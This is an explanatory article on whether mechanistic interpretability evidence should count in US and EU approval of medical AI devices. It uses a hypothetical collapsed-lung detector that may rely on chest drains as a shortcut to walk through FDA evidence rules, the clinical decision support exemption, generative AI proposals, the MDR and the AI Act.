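# Whether mechanistic explanations should count as evidence in medical AI approval

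## What is being decided, and what counts as an explanation

Medical AI is software that uses machine learning to help diagnose or treat patients, for example by reading X-rays or spotting abnormal heart rhythms. In the United States and the European Union, a company needs official permission or certification before it can sell much of this software. Reviewers judge the software mainly by how often it gives the right answer, and for which patients. Over roughly the past decade, researchers in a field called mechanistic interpretability have developed ways to work out which internal steps lead a trained model to a given answer. Whether their findings should count as evidence in approval decisions is a newer question, and people who argue about it often mean different things by "explanation", "mechanism" and "count".

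### What a regulator decides

A medical device regulator, such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the United States, decides whether a company may sell a particular product for a particular purpose. The FDA's authority covers software that its maker intends for the diagnosis, cure, mitigation, treatment or prevention of disease (Sandalow, Adams and Loud, 2025, *FDA Oversight*). The maker states what the device is for, and for which patients and settings. FDA staff then review whether it is safe and effective for that use, technically accurate, consistent across groups of patients and usable in a clinic. They also look at the training data and at how the maker manages risk, but most of the review concerns what the device does rather than how it does it.

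A medical device can reach the US market by one of three routes, depending on how risky it is and whether a similar device is already on sale. On the 510(k) route, the maker shows that its device is as safe and effective as a legally marketed one, the "predicate". FDA's *Premarket Notification 510(k)* calls this substantial equivalence. The De Novo route is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk and no predicate. A device that succeeds this way can become the predicate for later ones, according to FDA's *De Novo Classification Request*. Premarket approval is for the highest-risk devices, such as those that sustain life. FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* describes it as the agency's most stringent application.

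Nearly all medical AI takes the 510(k) route. *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) counted 1,614 AI devices in FDA's database in September 2026. Of these, 1,553 had come through 510(k), 40 through De Novo and 21 through premarket approval. About three quarters were for radiology. FDA formally "clears" 510(k) devices and "approves" only those that go through premarket approval, but people commonly use "approval" for all three routes.

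In the European Union, manufacturers seek a CE mark through a conformity assessment rather than approval from a single agency. For the lowest of four risk classes, they can generally declare conformity themselves. From class IIa upwards, an independent assessor called a notified body must take part, according to the certification company DQS.

A model's inner workings can matter little in practice, as a recent American case shows. In July, FDA (2026) cleared CXRDetectAI, software that flags chest X-rays with a suspected collapsed lung, or with fluid around the lung, so that a specialist reads them sooner. The company compared its product with another firm's earlier one on intended use, inputs, outputs, speed and accuracy. Both firms keep their algorithms secret, so the company states in its public summary only that "there are assumed differences in the algorithmic components", and that these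 raise no new questions of safety or effectiveness. This is a normal way to show substantial equivalence, and it doesn't require anyone to find out which features of an X-ray either network uses.

### A detector that may have learned to find the treatment

Suppose a company applies to sell a device that detects collapsed lungs on X-rays. In this condition, which doctors call pneumothorax, air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall, and the lung shrinks away from the wall. The usual sign on an X-ray is a thin line where the edge of the lung has moved inwards. The company trained the device on stored hospital X-rays, each labelled with whether the patient had a collapsed lung.

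Many of the patients with that label had already been treated when they were X-rayed. Treatment often means a chest drain, a tube inserted between the ribs to let the air out, and the drain is easy to see on the X-ray. Training rewards a network for using whatever predicts the label, so the invented detector may have learned to rely on the edge of the lung, the drain, or both, and its makers may not know which.

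The drain would be a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the available data without being a sign of the disease. A detector that relied on it could do well on stored cases but fail the patients who most need detection, those who have no drain because nobody has noticed their collapsed lung yet.

The detector is invented, but the problem comes from real data. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019; *Hidden Stratification* for short) reports that most of the collapsed-lung X-rays in CXR14, a large public collection from the US National Institutes of Health, show a chest drain. It points out that those patients are in much less danger because they have already been treated. In the test set that Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) took from the same collection for *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World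 Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, 1,692 of 2,665 collapsed-lung images (about 63%) had a drain. Researchers now build the fault into training data on purpose to study it. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) uses sets in which 75% of the positive cases contained a drain. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) lists other examples, such as pen marks in photographs of skin lesions and the position of the patient in X-rays for COVID-19.

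Suppose the application for the hypothetical detector includes both accuracy figures and an analysis of the network's internals. The company offers the analysis as proof that the detector relies on the lung, not the drain. A reviewer has to decide whether to count it as evidence.

### Three things that people call an explanation

The word "explanation" could describe at least three different things in that application.

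The most familiar kind is a post-hoc explanation, an account of a model's output that a separate method produces afterwards. In radiology this is usually a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking the parts of the image that supposedly mattered most. For the invented detector, a heatmap might light up the upper corner of the chest. The edge of the lung and the tip of a drain can both lie there, so the heatmap would do little to show which one the detector used. Heatmaps can also lack faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed. Because a separate method draws the heatmap, it can look sensible and still be wrong.

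An inherently interpretable model avoids that gap because its explanation is the model itself, whose decision steps a person can follow. A small decision tree is the standard example. A collapsed-lung detector of this type might measure the distance between the lung's edge and the chest wall and flag the patient if it exceeds a fixed number of millimetres. This is harder to achieve in imaging because something must first find the lung's edge, and if a neural network does that, a person still can't fully follow how the decision was made.

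Mechanistic evidence is evidence about which internal computations of a model cause its outputs. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines the field behind it as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. Following the researcher Chris Olah, the paper compares this work to reverse-engineering a compiled computer program. The field's basic unit is the feature, a property that the network represents internally, such as "there is a curve here". Formally, a feature is a direction in the space of the network's activations, the numbers that its artificial neurons produce when it processes an image. Features rarely match neurons one to one. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so nobody can just read off what each neuron is for.

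Features that connect with each other form circuits. If the whole network is a graph of neurons joined by weighted connections, a circuit is a smaller graph inside it that carries out one coherent piece of the computation. In the invented detector, one circuit might recognise tubes and contribute to the final score.

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka classify mechanistic work as post-hoc because researchers do it on a finished model. They are right about the timing, but it makes sense for a regulator to separate mechanistic work from other post-hoc methods because of another distinction they draw, between methods that only observe a network and methods that intervene in it. An intervention changes something inside the model and checks whether the output changes too. With the invented detector, a researcher could find the feature that responds to drains, switch it off, and see whether the collapsed-lung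 score drops on X-rays that show a drain. If the company claims that the detector ignores drains, this experiment could prove it wrong.

Observation alone gives weaker evidence. Pedersen and colleagues attached 17 probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, at successive depths of the image-reading part of MedCLIP, an AI model for medical images. Each probe was trained to detect a collapsed lung from the activations at its depth. The later probes were much more confident about the positive cases, and among healthy patients they were more confident about images with a drain than about images without one. The researchers read this as a sign that the model uses the drain as a shortcut, in line with earlier work on artificial shortcuts. They may well be right, but they changed nothing inside the network, so the result cannot establish that the drain caused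 any of the model's answers. Probing is often called mechanistic interpretability, so a reviewer who sees the word "mechanistic" in an application should check whether the evidence includes an intervention on the network.

### Two senses of "mechanism"

Doctors used the word "mechanism" long before computer scientists did. A disease mechanism is the biological process behind an illness or the effect of a treatment, such as air collecting around a lung and pushing it inwards. A model's mechanism is the computation that turns an image into a score. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka use a definition from philosophy of science that fits both: a structure that performs a function through its parts, what the parts do and how they are organised. Because both fields use the word, their database searches for "mechanistic interpretability" kept returning papers unrelated to neural networks.

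Someone can understand the mechanism of a disease without understanding the mechanism of a model that detects it, and vice versa. Medicine understands well how a lung collapses, but that doesn't help anyone find out what the invented detector computes. A researcher could also explain the detector completely, tracing every step by which it finds a drain and scores the patient accordingly, and the explanation would describe something with no causal role in the disease.

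People arguing about medical AI easily confuse how a treatment or device affects patients with how a program processes data. A common argument is that doctors prescribe drugs without knowing how they work, so nobody should demand to know how an algorithm works. The comparison between a drug's action in the body and a program's processing of data may still be a good one, but it needs to be argued for. The opposite mistake is to show that a model responds to a genuine sign of disease and conclude that the device must be good for patients. That depends on much else, including how often the model misses the sign and what doctors do with its alerts.

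Regulatory documents can use "mechanistic explanation" in a further sense. The CXRDetectAI summary describes some weak results as "mechanistically explained". For example, when checking for fluid around the lung on images from Fujifilm machines, the software correctly cleared 81.0% of patients without the condition, compared with 93.8% overall. The company attributes this to how those machines render broad, low-contrast areas. In support, it notes that detection of collapsed lung, which depends on finer detail, stayed accurate on the same machines. This is a reasonable hypothesis about how the images are produced, but it includes no evidence about what happens inside the model.

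### Levels of outcome validation

Regulators are used to evidence from outcome validation, which means testing a device by its results. This evidence comes in levels, each more expensive than the one before and closer to what patients care about.

1. Testers run the device on stored cases held back from training and compare its answers with a reference, usually the judgement of experts.
2. They repeat this on stored cases from other hospitals, machines and groups of patients.
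3. In a reader study, clinicians interpret the same cases with and without the device, which measures whether it improves their reading.
4. In a prospective study, a clinic runs the device on new patients as they arrive.
5. In a randomised trial, chance decides which patients receive care with the device, and researchers compare what happens to the two groups.

The test of CXRDetectAI belongs near the bottom of this list. The company ran the software on 839 stored X-rays, 190 of which showed a collapsed lung, and compared its answers with those of three radiologists. The X-rays came from several parts of the United States and were not in the training data. Most devices seem to have about this level of evidence. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched a trial registry and the medical literature for every AI device that FDA had cleared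 by early December 2025. Lunde could link only 34 of the 1,357 to a registered prospective trial, and 3 to a study of outcomes such as deaths, illness or readmission to hospital. The search would miss a trial that nobody registered or published, but hundreds of such trials are unlikely to exist.

The phrase "outcome evidence" can mislead, because for most AI devices it means accuracy on archived data rather than knowledge of what happens to patients. Mechanistic evidence is probably no match for a randomised trial, but a reviewer will seldom have a trial to compare it with.

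### Four questions in one

"Should mechanistic evidence count?" combines four questions, and a person can consistently say yes to some and no to others.

Whether a company may submit mechanistic explanations as evidence is a question about current law and practice. If it may, the regulator only has to read them.

Whether regulators should require mechanistic explanations is a question of policy. A requirement would burden every applicant, including makers of devices whose internals nobody yet knows how to analyse. It would make sense only if the methods were reliable enough for regulators to refuse approval based on them.

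A mechanistic explanation cannot replace outcome evidence. Suppose the company in the invented example proves beyond doubt that its detector's network ignores drains and responds only to the edge of the lung. Without separate measurements, the reviewer still would not know how many small collapses the detector misses, how often it raises a false alarm, or whether patients get treatment sooner because of it.

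The standard is much lower if a mechanistic explanation is only meant to support outcome evidence. An accuracy figure from stored X-rays is stronger evidence if there is good reason to think the detector based its results on the lungs. If the internal analysis shows that the detector relies on chest drains, the reviewer knows to ask next for its accuracy on patients without them.

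## What US law accepts as evidence and where explanation already matters

US device law has no special category for mechanistic evidence. A reviewer who receives the company's internal analysis of the hypothetical detector must assess it under general rules for scientific evidence, which FDA wrote decades before companies sold neural networks to hospitals. Explanation has a formal role elsewhere in the law, mostly in determining whether FDA reviews a piece of software at all.

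### The test of valid scientific evidence

Under 21 CFR 860.7, an FDA regulation that dates from 1978, a manufacturer can submit "any form of evidence", but the agency "relies upon only valid scientific evidence" when it decides whether there is reasonable assurance that a device is safe and effective. A company can therefore submit its analysis of the network, but whether FDA can rely on that analysis is a harder question.

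Under the definition, valid scientific evidence must come from well-controlled investigations, partially controlled studies, studies and objective trials without matched controls, well-documented case histories by qualified experts, or reports of significant human experience with a device already on sale. Qualified experts must also be able to conclude from this evidence, "fairly and responsibly", that there is reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness under the device's conditions of use. Isolated case reports, random experience, unsubstantiated opinions and reports with too little detail for a scientist to evaluate don't qualify.

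Most of that list was written with studies of patients in mind. But the company could switch off the feature that responds to chest drains, run 1,000 stored X-rays through the altered network and compare the scores with the original ones. This would be a controlled investigation in the ordinary sense, because each X-ray would serve as its own control. Other parts of the rules suggest that FDA can use such tests. The safety evidence it may require includes "nonclinical investigations including in vitro studies" (laboratory tests outside the body). A neighbouring rule on confidentiality counts "all studies and tests of the device itself" as safety and effectiveness data if they are meant to establish either. The natural reading is that a careful experiment on a network's internals can be valid scientific evidence, though FDA could read its list more narrowly.

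Such an experiment could hardly be enough alone. FDA considers a device effective if its use will provide clinically significant results in a significant portion of the target population. In the U.S. Code's *Classification of devices intended for human use*, Congress tells FDA to judge effectiveness from well-controlled investigations, including one or more clinical investigations "where appropriate". FDA can accept other valid scientific evidence instead only if it is sufficient to determine effectiveness. Proof that the hypothetical detector ignores drains would not meet that standard, but it could still contribute, because FDA has to decide whether the evidence is adequate "when taken as a whole".

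FDA's regulation also lists the essentials of a well-controlled clinical investigation, which are useful for weighing other kinds of evidence. They include clear objectives, a stated method of choosing subjects, steps to reduce bias, a quantitative comparison with a control, an account of the statistics, and a standardised version of the device.

All of these apply to an experiment on a network. The makers of the invented detector would write down in advance what should happen when they switch off the drain feature. They would pick the X-rays by a fixed rule, switch off other features of similar strength as a control, report the change in score with its uncertainty, and run everything on the version they plan to sell. If they instead sent a few hand-picked images with an engineer's view that a feature "looks like the lung edge", a reviewer could fairly dismiss that as unsubstantiated opinion.

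FDA may still consider material that fails the definition "in identifying a device the safety and effectiveness of which is questionable". Weak mechanistic evidence can therefore count against a device even when it could not count in its favour. A probe result like Pedersen and colleagues' would not help the makers of the invented detector show that it works, but it could lead the reviewer to ask for more tests.

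Anyone planning to apply for premarket approval can request a meeting with FDA about the type of valid scientific evidence they will need. FDA must specify the type of evidence in writing within 30 days of the meeting, and its answer is binding on the agency unless it could be contrary to public health. A company with a serious analysis of its model's internals could use the meeting to find out whether the analysis is worth submitting.

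The same part of the statute makes it harder for FDA to demand mechanistic evidence from every company, because Congress tells the agency to consider the "least burdensome appropriate means" of evaluating effectiveness. If 300 X-rays of untreated patients would show whether the hypothetical detector depends on drains, FDA would struggle to justify also asking for months of reverse engineering. If such X-rays were very hard to collect, the company could offer reverse engineering as the less burdensome option.

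These provisions apply directly when FDA classifies a type of device or decides on premarket approval. On the more common 510(k) route, a technical difference from the predicate device becomes a problem if it raises different questions of safety and effectiveness. In *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a background paper for an advisory committee, FDA thought generative AI would probably raise such questions when the predicate did not use it.

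A company could use mechanistic evidence here to argue that a new kind of network does nothing unfamiliar. But it gains little from an expensive analysis of the network's internals when competitors, such as the makers of CXRDetectAI, succeed on the same route without one.

### Describing the algorithm and proving that it works

FDA's rules for particular types of device show more concretely what the agency wants to know about an algorithm. Class II, the middle of three US risk classes, is for devices that need more than the basic rules for all devices, so FDA writes extra requirements for them, called special controls. A good example is *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer* (21 CFR 892.2060) in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. It covers software that helps a clinician judge whether a lesion on a scan looks like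 cancer. The invented detector would fall outside this rule, since a collapsed lung is not a cancer, but the rule is still useful here because it separates description from proof.

The company must describe its image analysis algorithms in detail, including their inputs and outputs, "each major component or block", and their limitations. A company could probably satisfy this with a diagram and text explaining that one component finds the lesion, another crops the image around it, a neural network scores it, and the software compares the score with a threshold. The wording does not require the company to find out which visual features the network uses.

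The performance tests are much more demanding. The company has to specify its test protocols and datasets beforehand and show that clinicians read scans better with the device than without it, which in practice means a reader study. It also has to test the software alone and report suitable accuracy measures, such as sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease whom the device catches) and specificity (the share without it whom the device correctly clears). A company whose reader study fails has not met the special controls, however well it describes its network, but one whose study succeeds may well have met them with only a plain block diagram.

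Evidence about a network's internals could still affect both the device's description and its label. If the makers of a cancer device discovered that its network responded to a surgeon's ink marks, it would be hard to justify leaving that out of the description of "algorithm limitations". They would also have to consider the label, which must warn users of situations in which the device may fail.

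Mechanistic work might have a larger effect on the choice of test cases. The dataset must contain enough cases from important groups to estimate performance in each, including groups that differ in "clinically relevant confounders". A confounder is a factor that accompanies the disease in the data and can distort the results, as a chest drain does for collapsed lung. Someone has to think of a confounder before collecting cases with and without it. A radiologist would probably think of drains, but a faint processing pattern from one hospital's scanner might go unnoticed until an analysis of the network revealed it. The special controls already require the comparison between groups, and mechanistic work could help a company or reviewer choose the right groups.

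### Explainability in FDA's AI guidance

FDA's general documents on AI treat explainability mainly as something users may need. In June 2024 the agency, with its Canadian and British counterparts, published transparency principles for machine-learning devices. The principles define transparency as how clearly the relevant people receive appropriate information about a device, including its purpose, development, performance and, when available, its logic. They define explainability as the degree to which that logic can be explained in a way a person can understand. The words "when available" imply that for some devices nobody can give the logic.

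FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on what applications for AI-enabled devices should include has a similar balance. The agency recommends that companies describe the model, including its architecture, inputs, outputs and features, and that they validate its performance separately. Much of the advice on transparency is about what users should see in the interface and the label. Such guidance, draft or final, does not bind companies, so a reviewer could not refuse the invented detector merely because its makers had ignored a recommendation about explanation.

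FDA acknowledged in its 2024 committee paper that the non-generative AI models in devices it already oversees are "generally considered reproducible, even if not fully explainable or transparent". Reproducing an output is a much lower standard than explaining why the model produced it.

FDA officials differ on how much explainability matters. Citeline's *US FDA Opinions Vary On AI's Black Box Issues. Will Uncertainty Follow?* reports that officials from the agency's centres for drugs and for biological products valued transparency but said that unexplainable models could be acceptable. The FDA's chief medical officer, Hilary Marston, was more worried, because reviewers like to redo the analyses they receive. Her concern is partly about checking results, which a reviewer may be able to do with the software and the data even if nobody understands the network.

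### The exemption for advice that clinicians can check

Explanation has its clearest legal effect in an exemption for software that advises clinicians. Congress created it in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, and the agency's current reading is in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), final guidance that it issued on January 29. Software that qualifies is not a medical device in law, so its maker needs no FDA permission to sell it. The software has to meet all four of these conditions:

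1. Its maker does not intend it to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test instrument, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis and test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health care professional's decisions on prevention, diagnosis or treatment, or makes recommendations about them.
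4. Its maker intends the professional to be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, and so not to rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

The invented detector fails the image condition because it analyses X-rays. FDA interprets this condition broadly. Software that measures something in a scan, or picks out normal and abnormal structures, remains a device. So does software that analyses an ordinary photograph for a medical purpose, even if the photograph was taken for another reason. The same condition excludes software that interprets heart tracings, genetic sequences or the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor.

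In one example from the guidance, a program takes a radiologist's written findings and drafts a summary with a specific diagnosis, based on clinical guidelines, for a professional to revise. FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against that program. In a paired example, the program also analyses the image to generate the findings, which makes it a device that FDA will oversee, and no explanation can change that. Since most authorised AI devices are for radiology, the exemption is irrelevant to most of the products for which people have proposed mechanistic evidence.

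FDA also considers how much direction software gives when it works from records and test results. It wants the software to inform a professional's judgement rather than replace it, so a ranked list of treatments is acceptable. In its 2026 guidance, FDA says it will not enforce the device rules for software that offers a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other conditions. This policy can cover a tool that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease from blood pressure, smoking and similar facts, but not one that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours.

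That leaves the condition about independent review, which sounds like a demand for explainable AI. What FDA recommends is more modest. The software or its label should state the intended use, the intended professional users and the patients, and identify the medical information that the software needs. It should also give a plain-language account of how the developers built and validated the algorithm. That account has three parts:

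- a summary of the general method, for which FDA's examples include statistical modelling, an expert panel and "AI/ML techniques"
- a description of the data, so that clinicians can tell whether it represents their own patients
- the results of clinical studies that validated the algorithm, including groups in which its performance is untested or varies a lot

FDA also recommends that the output show relevant facts about the individual patient and flag missing or unexpected input data. It applies these recommendations to complex and proprietary software as well as simple tools.

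None of this requires an account of a network's internal computations. FDA comes closest in its advice on individual patients, which says that clinicians will find a recommendation easier to understand if they can see "how the logic was applied for the patient". Its examples are matching a patient's data to the criteria in a guideline, comparing a patient with a reference database, and using a scheme for ranking recommendations. A kidney specialist could check the first by opening the guideline. A large neural network has no equivalent step to show, so its developer might add a post-hoc explanation, such as a list of the test results that supposedly mattered most.

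FDA's recommendations on independent review don't include a test of whether such a list is faithful to the model. The agency says some developers may need to run usability tests, which could show that doctors understand the list but not that it is faithful. Developers may use other methods to satisfy the condition, so they could offer mechanistic evidence, but they would have to turn it into something a clinician could use during an appointment.

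FDA also does not think that a professional can independently review the basis of a recommendation in an urgent situation. It worries about automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion, which gets worse under pressure. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that FDA has moved this time limit from the condition about supporting decisions to the one about independent review. FDA still has not said exactly when a decision becomes "time critical". A tool for spotting collapsed lungs would often fail the independent review condition under any definition, even if it worked only from written notes.

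The exemption is good evidence that US law values explanation, but it offers little support for mechanistic evidence in particular. Congress let the clinician's check replace FDA's, which works only if a busy clinician can judge the software's advice with ordinary medical knowledge. Mechanistic evidence is for specialists who can examine the network's internals and experiment on them. It would fit most naturally in an FDA review, which exempt software avoids.

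### The 2026 proposals for generative AI

Generative AI strengthens the case for looking inside a model, because nobody can test more than a tiny part of what it might do. A collapsed-lung detector takes one kind of image and produces a score, but a medical chatbot accepts any sentence a user types, and a small change of wording can change its answer. FDA's 2024 committee paper called it unreasonable to evaluate every conceivable input. It suggested that new qualitative methods might help characterise a model's autonomy, transparency and explainability, alongside the usual performance figures. This was only a remark in a discussion paper, but it left room for evidence about how a model works internally.

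On August 18, 2026, FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and invited comments until October 19. The paper is neither final nor draft guidance. In it, FDA did not set expectations for evidence in future applications, and left open whether it would need new legal powers to do what the paper describes.

The paper begins with a grid for judging risk. One axis is how independently the software acts, from only giving information, to directing an action, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. The other axis is how much harm could result from relying on a wrong output. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by the consultancy Innolitics, gives some of FDA's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low on the grid. Telling a patient with chest pain whether to go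 to the emergency department is high, even though the software only provides words. Adding "talk to your doctor" does not make such an instruction less directive.

The user's ability to check an answer matters here too. FDA is considering whether software for patients carries more risk than software for professionals, since patients may be less able to tell when an output is unreliable. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the agency sees this as consistent with the independent-review condition in the decision-support exemption. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) adds that FDA has similar concerns about measurement and signal-processing software, whose users may have no way to tell whether a number is right. In these cases, an account of how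 the model reached an answer would help only if it made it easier for a person to catch a wrong one.

For evidence before sale, FDA took its model from medical training. Medical schools and licensing bodies don't test doctors on every case they might meet, and the agency is considering a comparable assessment of competence for AI. It would start with benchmarking, which means running the device through reusable tests away from patients. Innolitics lists ten elements for these tests:

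| Group | What the tests would cover |
|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies; staying within the device's purpose; expressing uncertainty and deferring to clinicians |
| Clinical proficiency | Medical knowledge; gathering and analysing information; calculations such as doses; communication |
| Generalizability | Consistent answers when wording or conditions change; performance across groups of patients |
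| Agentic conduct, for software that carries out tasks in several steps | Planning safely, noticing errors in its tools and stopping for human approval |

A company would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions. The options range from running the device on stored patient data to a prospective study. The intermediate options are conversations with actors playing patients, clinicians' judgements of the device's answers in real cases, and "shadow deployment", in which the device works alongside a clinic but nobody acts on its outputs. FDA does not expect every device to need a prospective study.

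None of the ten elements concerns a model's internal computations. The test of expressed uncertainty, for example, would detect a chatbot that sounds sure about a disputed treatment, but it would not require anyone to find out what inside the model produces that confidence. FDA proposes to examine software much as a medical board examines a doctor, by asking it questions and watching it work.

The invented detector exposes a weakness in the comparison with doctors. An examiner who shows a radiologist 100 X-rays of collapsed lungs can assume that the radiologist is looking at the lungs. If all 100 patients had chest drains, a network could pass the same exam by detecting the drains. Better exams would catch this fault, and FDA's emphasis on changing conditions and different groups of patients should help. But the examiner still has to imagine a fault before testing for it, and a network can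 go wrong in ways that would never occur to someone used to examining people.

Lawyers and consultants have mostly seen the proposals as familiar rules in new language. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, argues that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially verification and validation, the standard checks that a device meets its specifications and its users' needs. Lenz mainly objects that FDA does not discuss how companies should set those specifications for software whose outputs vary. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) finds no sign of a separate standard of evidence for generative AI, and notes that FDA has not linked positions on the grid to its three device classes or to particular amounts of testing. Mechanistic evidence for a chatbot would therefore have to meet the general test of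 valid scientific evidence.

Some makers can avoid the difficulty through design. FDA cleared UpDoc, a product with a language model, through the 510(k) route in December 2025. Innolitics describes it as conversation on the outside and "a deterministic protocol on the inside". The language model handles the conversation, and fixed rules govern the medical decision. A reviewer can read those rules, so that part of the product is inherently interpretable. The conversation still needs testing, because the language model could misinterpret what a patient says and pass the wrong facts to the protocol.

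### Who could supply evidence about a foundation model

Many generative devices will run on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model trained by another company, which makes mechanistic evidence harder to produce. A device maker that rents access to a model over the internet can send it questions and read the answers, but usually only the model's developer can switch off a feature inside it. FDA noted in 2024 that device makers may struggle to obtain even basic facts about the architecture, training methods and training data of a model they build on.

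In the discussion paper, FDA suggests a voluntary "Foundation Model Device Master File" as a partial solution. The developer would give FDA confidential information about its model, and with the developer's permission, device makers could refer to the file in their applications without seeing trade secrets. Innolitics reports that FDA's list of possible contents includes the architecture, the origin of the training data, known failures in health care, results for different groups of patients, guardrails, and promises to announce updates. The list does not include an analysis of the model's internals, but a developer could presumably add one, and a confidential file would be a sensible place for it.

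The file would not authorise the model for any medical use. The device maker would still have to demonstrate safety and effectiveness independently (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). FDA wants to assess the finished product, and the law firm WSGR explains that results for the foundation model alone are unlikely to be enough because the device maker's prompts, guardrails, interface and sources of extra information can all change how the product behaves. A mechanistic finding has the same limitation. If a developer showed that a certain feature made its model cautious about drug doses, the device maker would need to check that the feature still had that effect with its own prompts in place.

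FDA also asks what would make a voluntary file useful when developers have "limited incentive to disclose". The incentive is probably weakest for the findings reviewers most want to see. A developer that finds an internal shortcut in its model has little commercial reason to report it, especially if device makers can get their products cleared without that information.

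## What European and British rules ask for

A company selling the hypothetical collapsed-lung detector in the European Union would have to satisfy two laws. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR), Regulation (EU) 2017/745, covers safety and clinical benefit. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, adds duties for "high-risk" AI systems, including some about whether people can interpret a system's output. Those duties don't apply to medical devices until August 2028. Great Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, and its device regulator has so far discussed explainability more than regulated it.

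### Clinical evaluation under the Medical Device Regulation

The MDR classifies software by the harm a wrong answer could cause. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa. It is in class IIb if a decision based on it could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and in class III if the decision could cause death or irreversible deterioration. A missed collapsed lung can kill, so the invented detector would probably fall into class IIb or III, and a notified body would have to assess it.

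The clinical evaluation is the most important evidence in that assessment. Under Article 61, the company's clinical data must provide "sufficient clinical evidence" that the device meets the MDR's safety and performance requirements in normal use, and that its benefits outweigh its risks. The company itself specifies how much evidence is sufficient and must justify that level. Annex XIV requires the company to plan the evaluation, collect existing clinical data, judge their quality, fill the gaps with new studies, and analyse unfavourable results as well as favourable ones. For a class III device, the company must usually run a clinical investigation, which is a study in human subjects.

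"Clinical data" here means only information about safety or performance that comes from using a device, whether in clinical investigations, published studies, published clinical experience or follow-up after sale. An experiment that switches off the detector's drain feature would probably not qualify, even if it used real patients' X-rays, because it tests an altered network that no clinic uses. The company could still submit it as non-clinical testing. The MDR lets some companies rely on non-clinical tests alone, but they have to show why clinical data would not be appropriate, which is hard to do for a device that diagnoses people.

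The Medical Device Coordination Group, a committee of national regulators, published guidance in 2020 that divides the evaluation of software into three parts:

1. Valid clinical association: the software's output has a well-founded link to the patient's condition.
2. Technical performance: the software generates that output accurately and reliably from its input.
3. Clinical performance: the output is clinically relevant when people use the software as intended.

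Valid clinical association concerns the network's output rather than how the network reached it. The makers of the hypothetical detector could cite textbooks showing that a displaced lung edge indicates a collapsed lung, but that argument assumes the network uses the lung edge. If it uses chest drains instead, the textbooks are irrelevant, although the score will still be associated with collapsed lungs in the company's data. An intervention on the network could test the assumption, but the guidance doesn't ask for one.

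Annex II of the MDR, on technical documentation, is the part of the regulation that comes closest to requiring a mechanistic explanation. The company must describe the device's principles of operation and its "mode of action, scientifically demonstrated if necessary". This requirement covers every kind of device, from bandages to pacemakers, and a software company can probably satisfy it by explaining that a neural network trained on labelled X-rays scores each new image. A notified body that suspected the network of relying on a shortcut could cite the phrase to ask for more.

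### What a hospital must be able to understand

An AI system is high-risk under the AI Act if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that falls under one of the EU product laws in Annex I and needs assessment by an outside body. The MDR is one of those laws, so the invented detector would be high-risk. Its makers would not need a second application, because Article 43(3), as amended by *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), makes the AI Act's technical requirements part of the MDR assessment. The amending regulation does not change the wording of Articles 13, 14 and 86 or Annex IV.

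Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately. A deployer is whoever uses the system professionally, in this case a hospital. The maker must supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, the circumstances in which it may cause harm and, when appropriate, its performance for particular groups. "Where applicable", the instructions must also describe any technical capability the system has to provide information that helps explain its output. This most naturally means that a company must describe an explanation feature if its system has one, but need not build one.

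Interpreting an output is much easier than explaining how a network produced it. Suppose the invented detector gives a patient a score of 0.8. The instructions could state that about 80% of patients with that score in the validation study had a collapsed lung, that the figure was lower among patients without a chest drain, and that blurred images often cause false alarms. The company could get all these facts from outcome validation, and a radiologist could use them to interpret the score sensibly.

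Article 14 is about human oversight. The maker must design the system so that the people in charge of it can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand its capacities and limitations and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly, with the help of whatever interpretation tools and methods are available
- disregard or reverse its output, or stop the system

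This does not require an account of internal computation either, but the word "correctly" gives a reviewer some reason to care about faithfulness. If the company's interpretation tool were a heatmap that highlighted the lung edge while the network was using the drain, the tool would cause the radiologist to misinterpret the output. A notified body could reasonably ask how the company knows that its heatmap is faithful. Article 14 doesn't name that test or set a standard for passing it.

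### What goes into the technical file

Annex IV lists what the maker must document for the authorities and notified bodies. Point 2(e) requires an assessment of the human oversight measures, including the technical measures needed to help deployers interpret outputs. A company could comply by assessing a heatmap, a confidence score or a training course for radiologists.

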